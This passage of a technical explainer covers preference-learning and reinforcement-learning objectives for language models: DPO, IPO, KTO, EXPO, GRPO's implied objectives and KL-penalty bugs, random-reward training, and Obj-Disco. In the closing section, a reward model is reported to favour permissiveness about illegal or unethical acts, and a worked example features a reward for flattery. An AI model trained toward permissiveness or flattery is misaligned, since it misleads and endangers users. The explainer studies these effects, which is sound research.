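Without the caution, both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one, so the improvement in the table comes from the caution. Caution suits jailbreaks because harmful responses score well by one standard and badly by the other. It could easily backfire in the Pell Grants example, where the useful information is also what users disagree about. The experiment tested only how reward models rank existing responses, not how a chatbot trained with those models would behave.

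### From the KL penalty to DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss still fits a reward. To find it, start with the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For each prompt, define a policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

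where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

If we substitute this for the reward, the objective for any policy $\pi$ becomes $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

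The earlier example had two responses with scores of 2 and 1, a reference model that produces each half the time, and $\beta=0.5$. With these values, the formula gives the better response a probability of 88 percent. The term $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is then 0.28 for the better response and −0.72 for the other. Adding $\beta\log Z$, which is 1.72, to each recovers the original scores.

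Researchers already knew this formula for the optimal policy, but $Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that training on preferences doesn't need it. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward of the policy being trained,

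$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and the DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to it, $-\log\sigma\left(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\right)$. Each update makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, and the update is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ loses no generality. Rewards that differ only by an amount set by the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and every such family of rewards contains one of this form. But because that amount is unknown, implicit rewards can't be compared across prompts. An implicit reward of 0.28 for an answer about cooking and −0.72 for an answer about law doesn't mean that the cooking answer is better.

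The Borda-count theorem also applies to DPO, because DPO and RLHF fit the same loss. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods have the same optimal policy even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided the best-fitting rewards are finite. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the 60 percent majority makes the optimal policy give A $1.5^{1/\beta}$ times as often as B, which is 98 percent of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1.

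### When all the raters agree

If every rater prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows. The best gap is infinite, so the optimal DPO policy never gives B, no matter how strongly $\beta$ penalizes moving away from the reference model.

This can happen even when people disagree. If A has a true win rate of 80 percent, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and many datasets have only one label per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think a separate reward model is less vulnerable in practice because developers regularise it, which keeps its scores finite. The resulting policy stays closer to the reference model.

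"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" proposes IPO as an alternative to DPO. IPO's reward for a response is its average win rate against responses from the policy that generated the data. When those responses are all equally likely, this average is the Borda count, while Bradley-Terry fitting produces a stretched version of it. A win rate can't exceed 1, so $\beta$ still matters when everyone agrees. With two responses and a reference model that produces each half the time, a unanimous winner gets a probability of 62 percent when $\beta$ is 1 and 99 percent when it is 0.1. For the 60 percent majority, IPO with $\beta=0.1$ produces A 73 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for DPO.

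Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also report a case where IPO and DPO choose different responses. Of four options, an all-rounder beats each rival 75 percent of the time, and a specialist beats one rival 99 percent of the time but loses to the other two 75 percent of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, IPO picked the all-rounder and DPO picked the specialist. The paper attributes DPO's choice to the 99 percent win rate. But if all pairs are equally common, the Borda-count theorem implies that DPO's optimum favours the all-rounder, whose average win rate is 0.69, over the specialist, whose average is 0.50. DPO's choice of the specialist presumably came from how the experiment sampled pairs or trained the policy.

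Like DPO, IPO measures change from the reference model. For each pair, its target is the reference model's log-ratio between the preferred and rejected responses, plus a margin of $1/(2\beta)$. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* notes that a model can therefore have zero loss and still rank the pair wrongly. If the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.4, the margin corrects the order only if $\beta$ is below 0.36.

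### Implied human values

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives the implicit model of how people value outcomes in preference losses. It uses prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under uncertainty. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and losses matter more to them than equal gains. For the median person in their experiments with money, a gain of $z$ dollars is worth $z^{0.88}$ and a loss of $z$ dollars is worth $-2.25\,z^{0.88}$. Gaining $10 is therefore worth 7.6 and losing $10 is worth −17.1.

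For language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues replace dollars with implicit reward. In DPO, the reference point is the loser's implicit reward, and the value function is $\log\sigma$. If the winner and loser start with equal implicit rewards, raising the winner's by 2 points increases the value by 0.57, while lowering it by 2 points decreases the value by 1.43. DPO therefore behaves as if people were averse to losses.

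Ethayarajh and colleagues define a "human-aware" loss as one that only requires a value function that never decreases and has diminishing returns for gains, so many functions qualify. They prove that the losses of DPO and of PPO, a reinforcement learning method common in RLHF, meet this definition. The proof concerns the form of the equations and is not evidence that people value text this way. They acknowledge that a value function for monetary gambles is almost certainly wrong for text.

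They also designed a loss of their own, KTO. It needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response, not a pair. With its default weights, the loss is

$$1-\sigma(\hat r-z_0)\ \text{ if desirable},\qquad 1-\sigma(z_0-\hat r)\ \text{ if undesirable}$$

where $z_0$ is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, estimated roughly during training. The loss is nearly flat when $\hat r$ is far from $z_0$, so KTO almost ignores responses whose implicit rewards strongly contradict their labels. That is useful if the labels are wrong, but it also means the model may never learn difficult examples.

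KTO and DPO can treat disagreement among raters very differently. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A to B, the reference model gives A 30 percent of the time and B 70 percent, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal DPO policy gives A only 39 percent of the time, even though its implicit reward is higher for A. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the optimal KTO policy always gives A. They regard this as an advantage, but it would be a disadvantage if the other 40 percent preferred B ten times as strongly.

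In experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's accuracy from 40.0 to 53.5 percent. KTO scored only 42.5 percent with a value function shaped like DPO's, so the shape seems to matter. But a simplified version of PPO that gave every winner a reward of 1 and every loser −1 did as well as DPO on all but the largest model, which suggests that a sophisticated reward may not matter much.

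### When the policy cannot express the reward

DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the policy can assign any probability to any response. Real language models can't do this because they have far fewer weights than there are possible responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that in this case DPO can lower the expected reward even with unlimited, perfectly accurate preference data.

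Their example has one prompt and three responses, good, best and worst, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, in that order. The reference model has $\theta=0$, so each response has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 2.

Measured from the worst response, the true rewards are 1 for good, 2 for best and 0 for worst. The implicit rewards measured the same way are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. No value of $\theta$ matches, because the model can't raise both good and best above worst. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO picks the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. With $\beta=1$, the comparisons between good and worst fit best at $\theta=1$, those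 between best and worst at −2, and those between good and best at −0.5. The result therefore depends on which comparisons are most common:

| Training | Good (%) | Best (%) | Worst (%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 33 | 33 | 33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21 | 48 | 31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, good–worst pairs 10 times as common as each other pair | 47 | 21 | 32 | 1.90 |
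| RLHF with the true reward | 9 | 66 | 25 | 2.42 |

In the third row, DPO makes the best response less likely than before, and the expected reward falls. This happens whenever good–worst pairs are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds of pair. Raters prefer good to worst exactly as often as they should, so the labels aren't misleading, but the model can only learn this preference by making the best response less likely.

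RLHF with the true reward can't lower the expected reward, whatever the model's limitations. The reference model has no penalty, so another policy can only score higher if it gets more reward. This comparison favors RLHF, because a real reward model is trained on the same sort of data and has errors of its own.

The single adjustable number is artificial, but real models also have to change the probabilities of many responses together. The example can't show how often this reverses a preference in practice.

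### Why the winner can become less likely

DPO training can also make a winner less likely while its lead over the loser grows. Gopalan and colleagues call this likelihood displacement and cite work by Noam Razin and others on how a single training step can cause it. DPO's loss, like CPO's, permits this because it depends only on the ratio of the two responses' likelihoods, so both can become less likely as long as the loser's likelihood falls by a larger factor. One plausible cause is that the two responses share much of their text, as in the experiments by Richardson and colleagues.

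When the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses must gain it. For the earlier question about drinking brake fluid, suppose the model can give an answer with no warnings, one warning or three warnings, and initially gives each a third of the time. Raters compare only the first two and prefer the answer with one warning. Suppose the model learns this by multiplying an answer's relative probability by $e^\theta$ for each warning it contains. At $\theta=1$, the DPO loss with $\beta=1$ has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, as intended. But the preferred answer's probability has fallen from 33 to 11 percent, and the model now gives the answer with three warnings 84 percent of the time.

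The implicit rewards at that point are −2.07 for the answer with no warnings, −1.07 for the one with one warning and 0.93 for the one with three. The policy is therefore optimal for a reward that favours the three-warning answer, which nobody compared with any other. This change might be harmless or even welcome, but the DPO loss would be the same if the answer that gained probability contained dangerous instructions.

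The reference model constrains the policy less in DPO than in RLHF. In RLHF, the KL penalty covers every response the policy might give, so it penalizes moving 84 percent of the probability to one answer. The DPO loss includes the reference model's probabilities only for the two responses in each pair. The two objectives have the same optimum if the policy can express any reward and the comparisons cover all the responses, but neither condition holds in this example.

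### Implicit and explicit rewards on new prompts

An implicit reward and an explicit reward model can fit the same preferences equally well but score new responses differently. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises compared with learning from an explicit reward. The two may generalise differently because an explicit reward model can raise one response's score without lowering any other, while an implicit reward is tied to probabilities that must add up to 1. Ordinary DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs. In RLHF, the reward model scores fresh responses from the policy during training, so a developer could notice a sudden excess of warnings in them and collect new comparisons.

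Gopalan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained three small models with DPO and measured their accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Accuracy here means how often a model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. When the training data came from the same benchmark, accuracy rose by between 55 and 77 percent relative to the untrained model. With data from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it rose by only 14 percent for the two Llama models and fell by 8 percent for the Qwen model.

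So DPO's gains carried over poorly to new kinds of data. But the measure uses only the policy's probabilities, while the implicit reward compares them with the reference model's, so it doesn't show how accurate the implicit reward is. The experiment also didn't include an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs, which might have had just as much trouble. The results are a reason for caution about implicit rewards, but they don't prove that explicit ones generalise better.

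### Proposed repairs

AuxDPO, the remedy by Gopalan and colleagues, adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers can fit preferences that the policy can't express, and developers discard them after training. The method restricts them to reward changes that would not affect RLHF's first step away from the reference model, so that they don't also fit the preferences that the policy should learn.

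In the example with three responses, this restriction requires good and best to have the same $\delta$. The comparisons between good and best then determine $\theta$, and $\delta$ accounts for how far both are above worst. With $\beta=1$, $\theta=-0.5$ fits the preferences perfectly, whichever pairs are most common. The expected reward is 2.20, above the reference model's 2.00 but below RLHF's 2.42. The theory behind AuxDPO is an approximation for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference model, so some shortfall at $\beta=1$ is unsurprising.

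AuxDPO beat DPO in all the main comparisons that Gopalan and colleagues report. For the three models trained on UltraFeedback, the improvement on RewardBench 2 was between 18 and 43 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25.4 percent of the questions correctly before this training, 27.1 percent after DPO and 39.3 percent after AuxDPO. IPO reached 31.7 percent on the same test and did slightly better than AuxDPO in one comparison that used a smaller model. With large models, AuxDPO enforces its restriction only approximately, on one batch of data at a time.

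Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) drop the implicit reward in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. They object that DPO and IPO change a policy even when it already matches people's preferences. Suppose the reference model gives A 60 percent of the time and 60 percent of people prefer A. DPO with $\beta=1$ multiplies the reference model's odds of 1.5 by the preference odds, also 1.5, so the trained policy gives A 69 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, no loss in a broad family including DPO and IPO can improve a policy on prompts where it is poor without making it worse on prompts where it is already ideal.

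By "ideal" they mean a policy whose probabilities reproduce people's preferences. If 60 percent of people prefer A to B, the policy should give A 1.5 times as often as B. They propose two losses, both called EXPO. One compares the policy's own odds with people's choices and adds a separate penalty for leaving the reference model. Without the penalty, it is the same as the CPO loss with $\beta=1$. The other is

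$$\left(\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\left[\lambda\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+(1-\lambda)\right]\right)^2$$

Averaged over many raters, this moves the policy towards a mixture of the reference model's preferences and the raters', with $\lambda$ setting the proportions. If the two sets of preferences already agree, the policy doesn't change.

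Hu and colleagues tested EXPO on three responses with ideal probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. With very little weight on the reference model, EXPO came close to them, while DPO and IPO gave almost all the probability to the most popular response. They also trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's preference data and on film reviews. With GPT-4 as the judge, both versions of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO.

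Whether EXPO is an improvement depends on what the developers intended. Reproducing people's preferences makes more sense for questions of taste, where a policy that always gives the most popular answer ignores everyone else, than for questions of fact. Rafailov and colleagues note that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to repeat it in half of its answers. And if the 40 percent in the first example care ten times as much about B, a policy that gives B 40 percent of the time may still give it too rarely. EXPO can't account for this because it learns from the same choices as DPO, which don't show how much anyone cares.

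## What reinforcement learning updates maximise

When a language model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is its pass rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that some popular training methods maximise something other than the average pass rate because of how their updates weight the sampled answers.

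### Three ways to weight an answer

The methods share one procedure. The model writes $M$ answers to a question $x$, a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and each answer $y_i$ gets a weight $Z_i$. An update then moves the model's adjustable numbers a small step in the direction

$$\frac{Z_1\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)+\cdots+Z_M\nabla\log\pi(y_M\mid x)}{M}$$

The gradient $\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction in which the log-probability of $y_i$ rises fastest, so a positive weight makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The methods differ in the weights:

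- **REINFORCE**, which dates from 1992, gives a right answer a weight of 1 and a wrong one 0.
- **Rejection sampling** averages over the right answers only, and skips the question if there are none.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward of the group of $M$ answers, and divides by the group's standard deviation.

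The gradient of $\log\pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$. Averaging over the model's own answers multiplies each term by $\pi$, which cancels the division. With REINFORCE's weights, this leaves the sum of $\nabla\pi(y)$ over all right answers, which is the gradient of the pass rate $p$.

Adding the same number to every weight doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. Only the gap $w(p)$ between the weights of a right and a wrong answer matters. The average update is therefore $w(p)\,\nabla p$, which is the gradient of whatever function of $p$ has $w(p)$ as its derivative. If $M$ is large, the results are:

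| Method | Gap $w(p)$ | Function it climbs | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $1$ | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | $1/p$ | $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The last three columns show how much a small increase in the pass rate is worth on a hard, a medium and an easy question. Under GRPO, an increase on a question the model almost always gets right is worth five times as much as the same increase on one it gets right half the time. Developers usually justify such weights as a way to reduce noise in the updates, and the objective that GRPO's weights imply, the arcsine of the square root of the pass rate, seems to be unintended.

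The weights are less extreme with fewer samples. If the model writes 16 answers to a question with a pass rate of 0.01, all 16 are wrong 85 percent of the time. Rejection sampling then skips the question, and GRPO gives every answer a weight of zero because every reward equals the average. With 16 answers, Davis and Recht's formulas give weights of 14.9, 2 and 1.01 for rejection sampling, and 3.7, 1.9 and 3.7 for GRPO.

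### The same optimum, different trade-offs

All three functions rise with the pass rate, so a sufficiently flexible model has the same optimum under each of them: answering every question correctly every time. If the training set contained only one question, the three objectives would be equivalent. Davis and Recht compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard classification losses, which usually produce similar classifiers when there is enough data. They see no reason to prefer any of the other functions to the pass rate itself.

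The choice matters when a model can't do everything at once. Suppose an update would lower the pass rate on a medium question from 50 to 47 percent and raise it by one point on either a hard question or an easy one. The total change in each objective would be:

| Gain that costs 3 points on the medium question | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question, from 1 to 2 percent | −0.02 | +0.63 | +0.02 |
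| Easy question, from 99 to 100 percent | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.14 |

Both changes make the model worse on average, but both increase GRPO's objective, while only the first increases rejection sampling's. The two objectives share an optimum, but even a model that could reach it might learn the questions in a different order under each method, and training usually stops before then.

### Letting the samples set the objective

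*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the logarithm is the right function to maximise, since ordinary supervised training also maximises the log-probability of the correct answer. The logarithm can be written as a series:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail. REINFORCE's objective corresponds to the first term alone. Averaging over the right answers among $N$ samples gives, in expectation, exactly the gradient of the first $N$ terms. More samples normally just make the estimate less noisy, but here they also bring the objective closer to the logarithm. The paper's method, MaxRL, is essentially the rejection sampling that Davis and Recht analysed, with an extra term to reduce noise.

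Davis and Recht doubt the analogy with supervised training because the logarithm has no natural interpretation as a likelihood to maximise unless each question has a single correct answer. The MaxRL paper partly avoids this problem by treating the model's reasoning as a hidden step and only the final result as the answer. This works for a sum with one solution, but is less convincing for the paper's maze experiments, where several paths can be correct.

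The experiments suggest that the weights matter in practice. On mazes, a small model trained by GRPO with 128 samples per maze did worse than one trained by MaxRL with 16. The researchers also trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics questions. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO when each model had one attempt per question. With many attempts and a perfect checker, the GRPO models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as the MaxRL models to reach the same success rate. The researchers suspect that GRPO's high weight on easy questions contributes to its loss of variety, but leave a detailed analysis to future work.

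### Short right answers and long wrong ones

GRPO as originally published also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this creates a second unintended preference. Suppose half the answers in a group are right, so that a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one −1. Each token then gets a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 in a 100-token answer, but only 0.001 or −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore favours short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

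Researchers had often taken longer answers during training as a sign that a model was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with their own variant, Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the divisions by length and by standard deviation. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, so the length bias can't explain all of the growth. But under GRPO, answers kept growing after the reward levelled off, and wrong answers ended up much longer than under Dr. GRPO.

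Other experiments suggest the same thing. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than models trained only on right ones. In *R²PO* (2026), the average length of wrong answers rose from 281 to 295 tokens between an early stage of GRPO training and a later one, while right answers stayed at 212. The increase was small and was measured on only 100 questions.

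The bias affects only questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. If all the answers in a group are right, their weights are zero whatever their length, so the updates don't push a model that is always right towards shorter answers.

GRPO's division by length also appears in all five open-source implementations of PPO that Liu and colleagues checked. PPO's published formula doesn't contain it, so anyone who worked out the objective from the formula would have missed it. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every text has the same length.

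### How GRPO combines rewards with a reference model

GRPO as originally published also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. In ordinary RLHF, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out the policy at which GRPO's updates would stop. Any response that this policy still gives has the probability

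$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1-A(y)/\beta}$$

where $A(y)$ is the response's average advantage, meaning its reward after GRPO's subtraction and division.

The two formulas can give very different results. Suppose a question has two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives the better one only 0.1 percent of the time. With $\beta=1$, RLHF's optimal policy gives it 0.27 percent of the time. GRPO's optimal policy gives it 3.2 percent of the time with groups of two and 50 percent with very large groups. When the better answer is rare, the rewards in a large group have a small standard deviation, and GRPO divides by that standard deviation, which gives the rare answer a large advantage.

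Vojnovic and Yun prove that, with large groups, the better of two answers ends up with probability at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, provided the reference model gives it a nonzero probability. A popular software library set $\beta$ to 0.04 by default, which makes this probability at least 99.8 percent. At that setting, the reference model has almost no influence on such questions. In practice, though, the model would have to produce the better answer at least once before training could reinforce it.

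Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how strong people's preferences are. In the earlier example, 60 percent of users weakly preferred response A and 40 percent strongly preferred B. If one user scores all the responses in a group, the division makes the strong preference count no more than the weak one. With groups of two, $\beta=0.04$ and a reference model that gives each response half the time, GRPO's policy gives A 91 percent of the time, even though B has the higher average value. The Borda-count theorem described a similar effect for reward models, which get no information about the strength of a preference. Here the developers have the numerical scores, but the update discards their scale.

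### A penalty with the wrong gradient

Part of the difference from RLHF comes from the penalty. GRPO's designers meant it to estimate $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the usual divergence of the policy from the reference model. Vojnovic and Yun show that the penalty's gradient is instead that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\Vert\pi)$, which averages over the reference model's responses, and say it is unclear whether this was intended. They call the second divergence "reverse", but many papers use that word for the first.

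Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the problem to a common programming shortcut. The divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so changing the policy affects it in two ways: by changing the value computed for each response and by changing how often each response occurs. Software that samples some responses and differentiates a formula for each one captures only the first effect. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the consequences for three common formulas, where $u$ is the response's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy:

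| Formula | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log u$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as intended | Zero |
| $\tfrac12(\log u)^2$ | A different quantity | That of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as intended |
| $u-\log u-1$ (used in GRPO) | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as intended | That of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\Vert\pi)$ |

These results hold when the responses come from the current policy. A developer who used the first formula would see a sensible number on the monitoring screen, but on average the penalty would have no effect on the model.

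GRPO's formula does have an effect, but it is uneven. Suppose the policy gives a response half the time and the reference model gives it 0.1 percent of the time. The intended penalty would push the response's probability down with a weight of $\log 500$, or 6.2, while GRPO's formula uses a weight of about 1. If the two probabilities are swapped, the intended penalty pushes the response's probability up with a weight of 6.2, and GRPO's formula does so with a weight of 499. GRPO's penalty therefore does little to stop the policy from making a rare response common, but it makes a very large correction when the policy happens to produce a response that it has made rare.

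That may explain why *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which tried all three formulas on a different type of language model, reports gradient spikes with the third formula and stable training with the second. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a simple fix: an option in verl, a widely used training library, that reports the third formula's value but uses the second one's gradient. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), popular GRPO implementations used the uncorrected version.

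### Which right answers survive

The pass rate doesn't distinguish between right answers. A model that always gives the same correct solution scores as well as one that gives a hundred different correct solutions, so infinitely many policies are optimal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows how the intended KL penalty selects among them. As its weight $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the filtered model, the original model with its wrong answers removed and the relative frequencies of the right ones unchanged.

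The version of GRPO that Vojnovic and Yun analysed doesn't optimise exactly this penalised objective, although Dymetman describes GRPO as doing so. Vojnovic and Yun's formula still leads to the same conclusion on this point. All correct answers to a question have the same advantage, so GRPO multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor.

In practice, training often reduces variety. Dymetman argues that this happens because a real model may be unable to represent the filtered model, but can easily give one memorised answer every time. In a small example, a model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the sequence is valid if the first and last tokens match. The model chooses the last token by looking only at the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model's spread over all nine valid sequences. With $\beta=0.2$, the best policy that training found gave 97 percent of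 its probability to 000, 111 and 222. With $\beta=0.1$, it gave 97 percent to 000 alone.

By one standard measure, the same limited model could have stayed much closer to the filtered model, but the policy that did so was valid only 39 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent before training. So whether the collapse is a failure depends on how much validity the developer would give up for variety. A more flexible model that could represent the filtered model also collapsed when $\beta$ was small, so the training process causes some of the problem.

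### Learning from random rewards

Suppose the reward for each answer depends only on a coin toss. Every policy then has an expected reward of 0.5, so all policies are equally good under the objective. GRPO's weights average zero for every answer, right or wrong, so the average update should also be zero.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose 21.4 points from 49.4 percent, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards. Random rewards mostly failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families, and made some of them worse.

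Their explanation depends on a detail of GRPO that the calculations above leave out. GRPO can take several steps on the same batch of answers, and it clips the updates so that moving a token's probability more than, say, 20 percent from where it started doesn't increase the objective further. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08, but a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, which could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

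Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned with Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for answers without code. After training on random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6 percent of its answers. When the researchers turned clipping off, they didn't see the same steady improvement, but accuracy in those runs rose or fell by chance, which makes the comparison less clear.

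Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They bound the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes a model's answers less varied, but that alone doesn't make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama models, and argue that stronger models benefit more. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. The model almost never wrote code, so strengthening a habit of writing code can't explain those gains.

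*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the Qwen result to contamination, meaning that the model had probably seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that when the model was shown the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. Shao and colleagues found that the rewards unrelated to correct answers changed the Qwen model's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended.

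The starting score may also have understated the model's ability. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.6 percent of MATH-500 when given questions in its standard chat format and 69 percent when given the questions alone. Shao and colleagues raised its accuracy to 64.4 percent by making it begin each answer with a sentence about using Python. Random-reward training raised it to about 71 percent, so most of the improvement was available without any training.

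These findings make it likely that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had, but they don't explain why random updates bring them out so reliably. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests using random rewards to measure how much a model can improve without feedback on correctness. A run with random rewards is also a useful control when testing a new reward, because a rise in accuracy alone doesn't show that the new reward caused it.

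## Describing a learned reward in plain language

GRPO's weights follow from a short formula, so a little calculus shows what they favour. A reward model's scores come instead from a network with millions or billions of parameters, so researchers have to estimate what it rewards from examples.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, a program that describes a learned reward as a short list of weighted objectives in plain English. For one reward model designed to favour helpful answers, the list contained more specific practical advice (0.35), longer answers (0.27) and more permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08).

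### Building a list of objectives

Obj-Disco needs the reward model's scores and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the language model saved at intervals during training. It approximates the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ by a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)\approx c+\sum_{n=1}^{k}w_n\,s_n(x,y)$$

Here $s_n$ is a rating from 0 to 1 of how well the response meets objective $n$. Another language model, the judge, supplies the ratings. The user chooses the number of objectives $k$, and the program adds them one at a time:

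1. It draws 100 random prompts and keeps the 25 whose scores the current list predicts worst.
2. It shows a language model how the responses to these prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and asks what the training seems to encourage.
3. It has the judge rate responses on each proposed objective, refits the weights, and picks the objective that reduces the squared error most.
4. It checks that a panel of judges gives similar ratings and that the average rating follows a smooth curve over the course of training. If either check fails, it discards the objective.
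5. It returns to the first step until the list is long enough.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for detail and 0.2 for flattery. A response with both scores 0.7, one with only detail scores 0.5, one with only flattery scores 0.2, and one with neither scores 0. If a list of features used to predict the score contains only detail, the best predictions are 0.6 for the detailed responses and 0.1 for the others. Every flattering response scores 0.1 more than predicted and every other response scores 0.1 less, so adding flattery to the list would remove all the remaining error.

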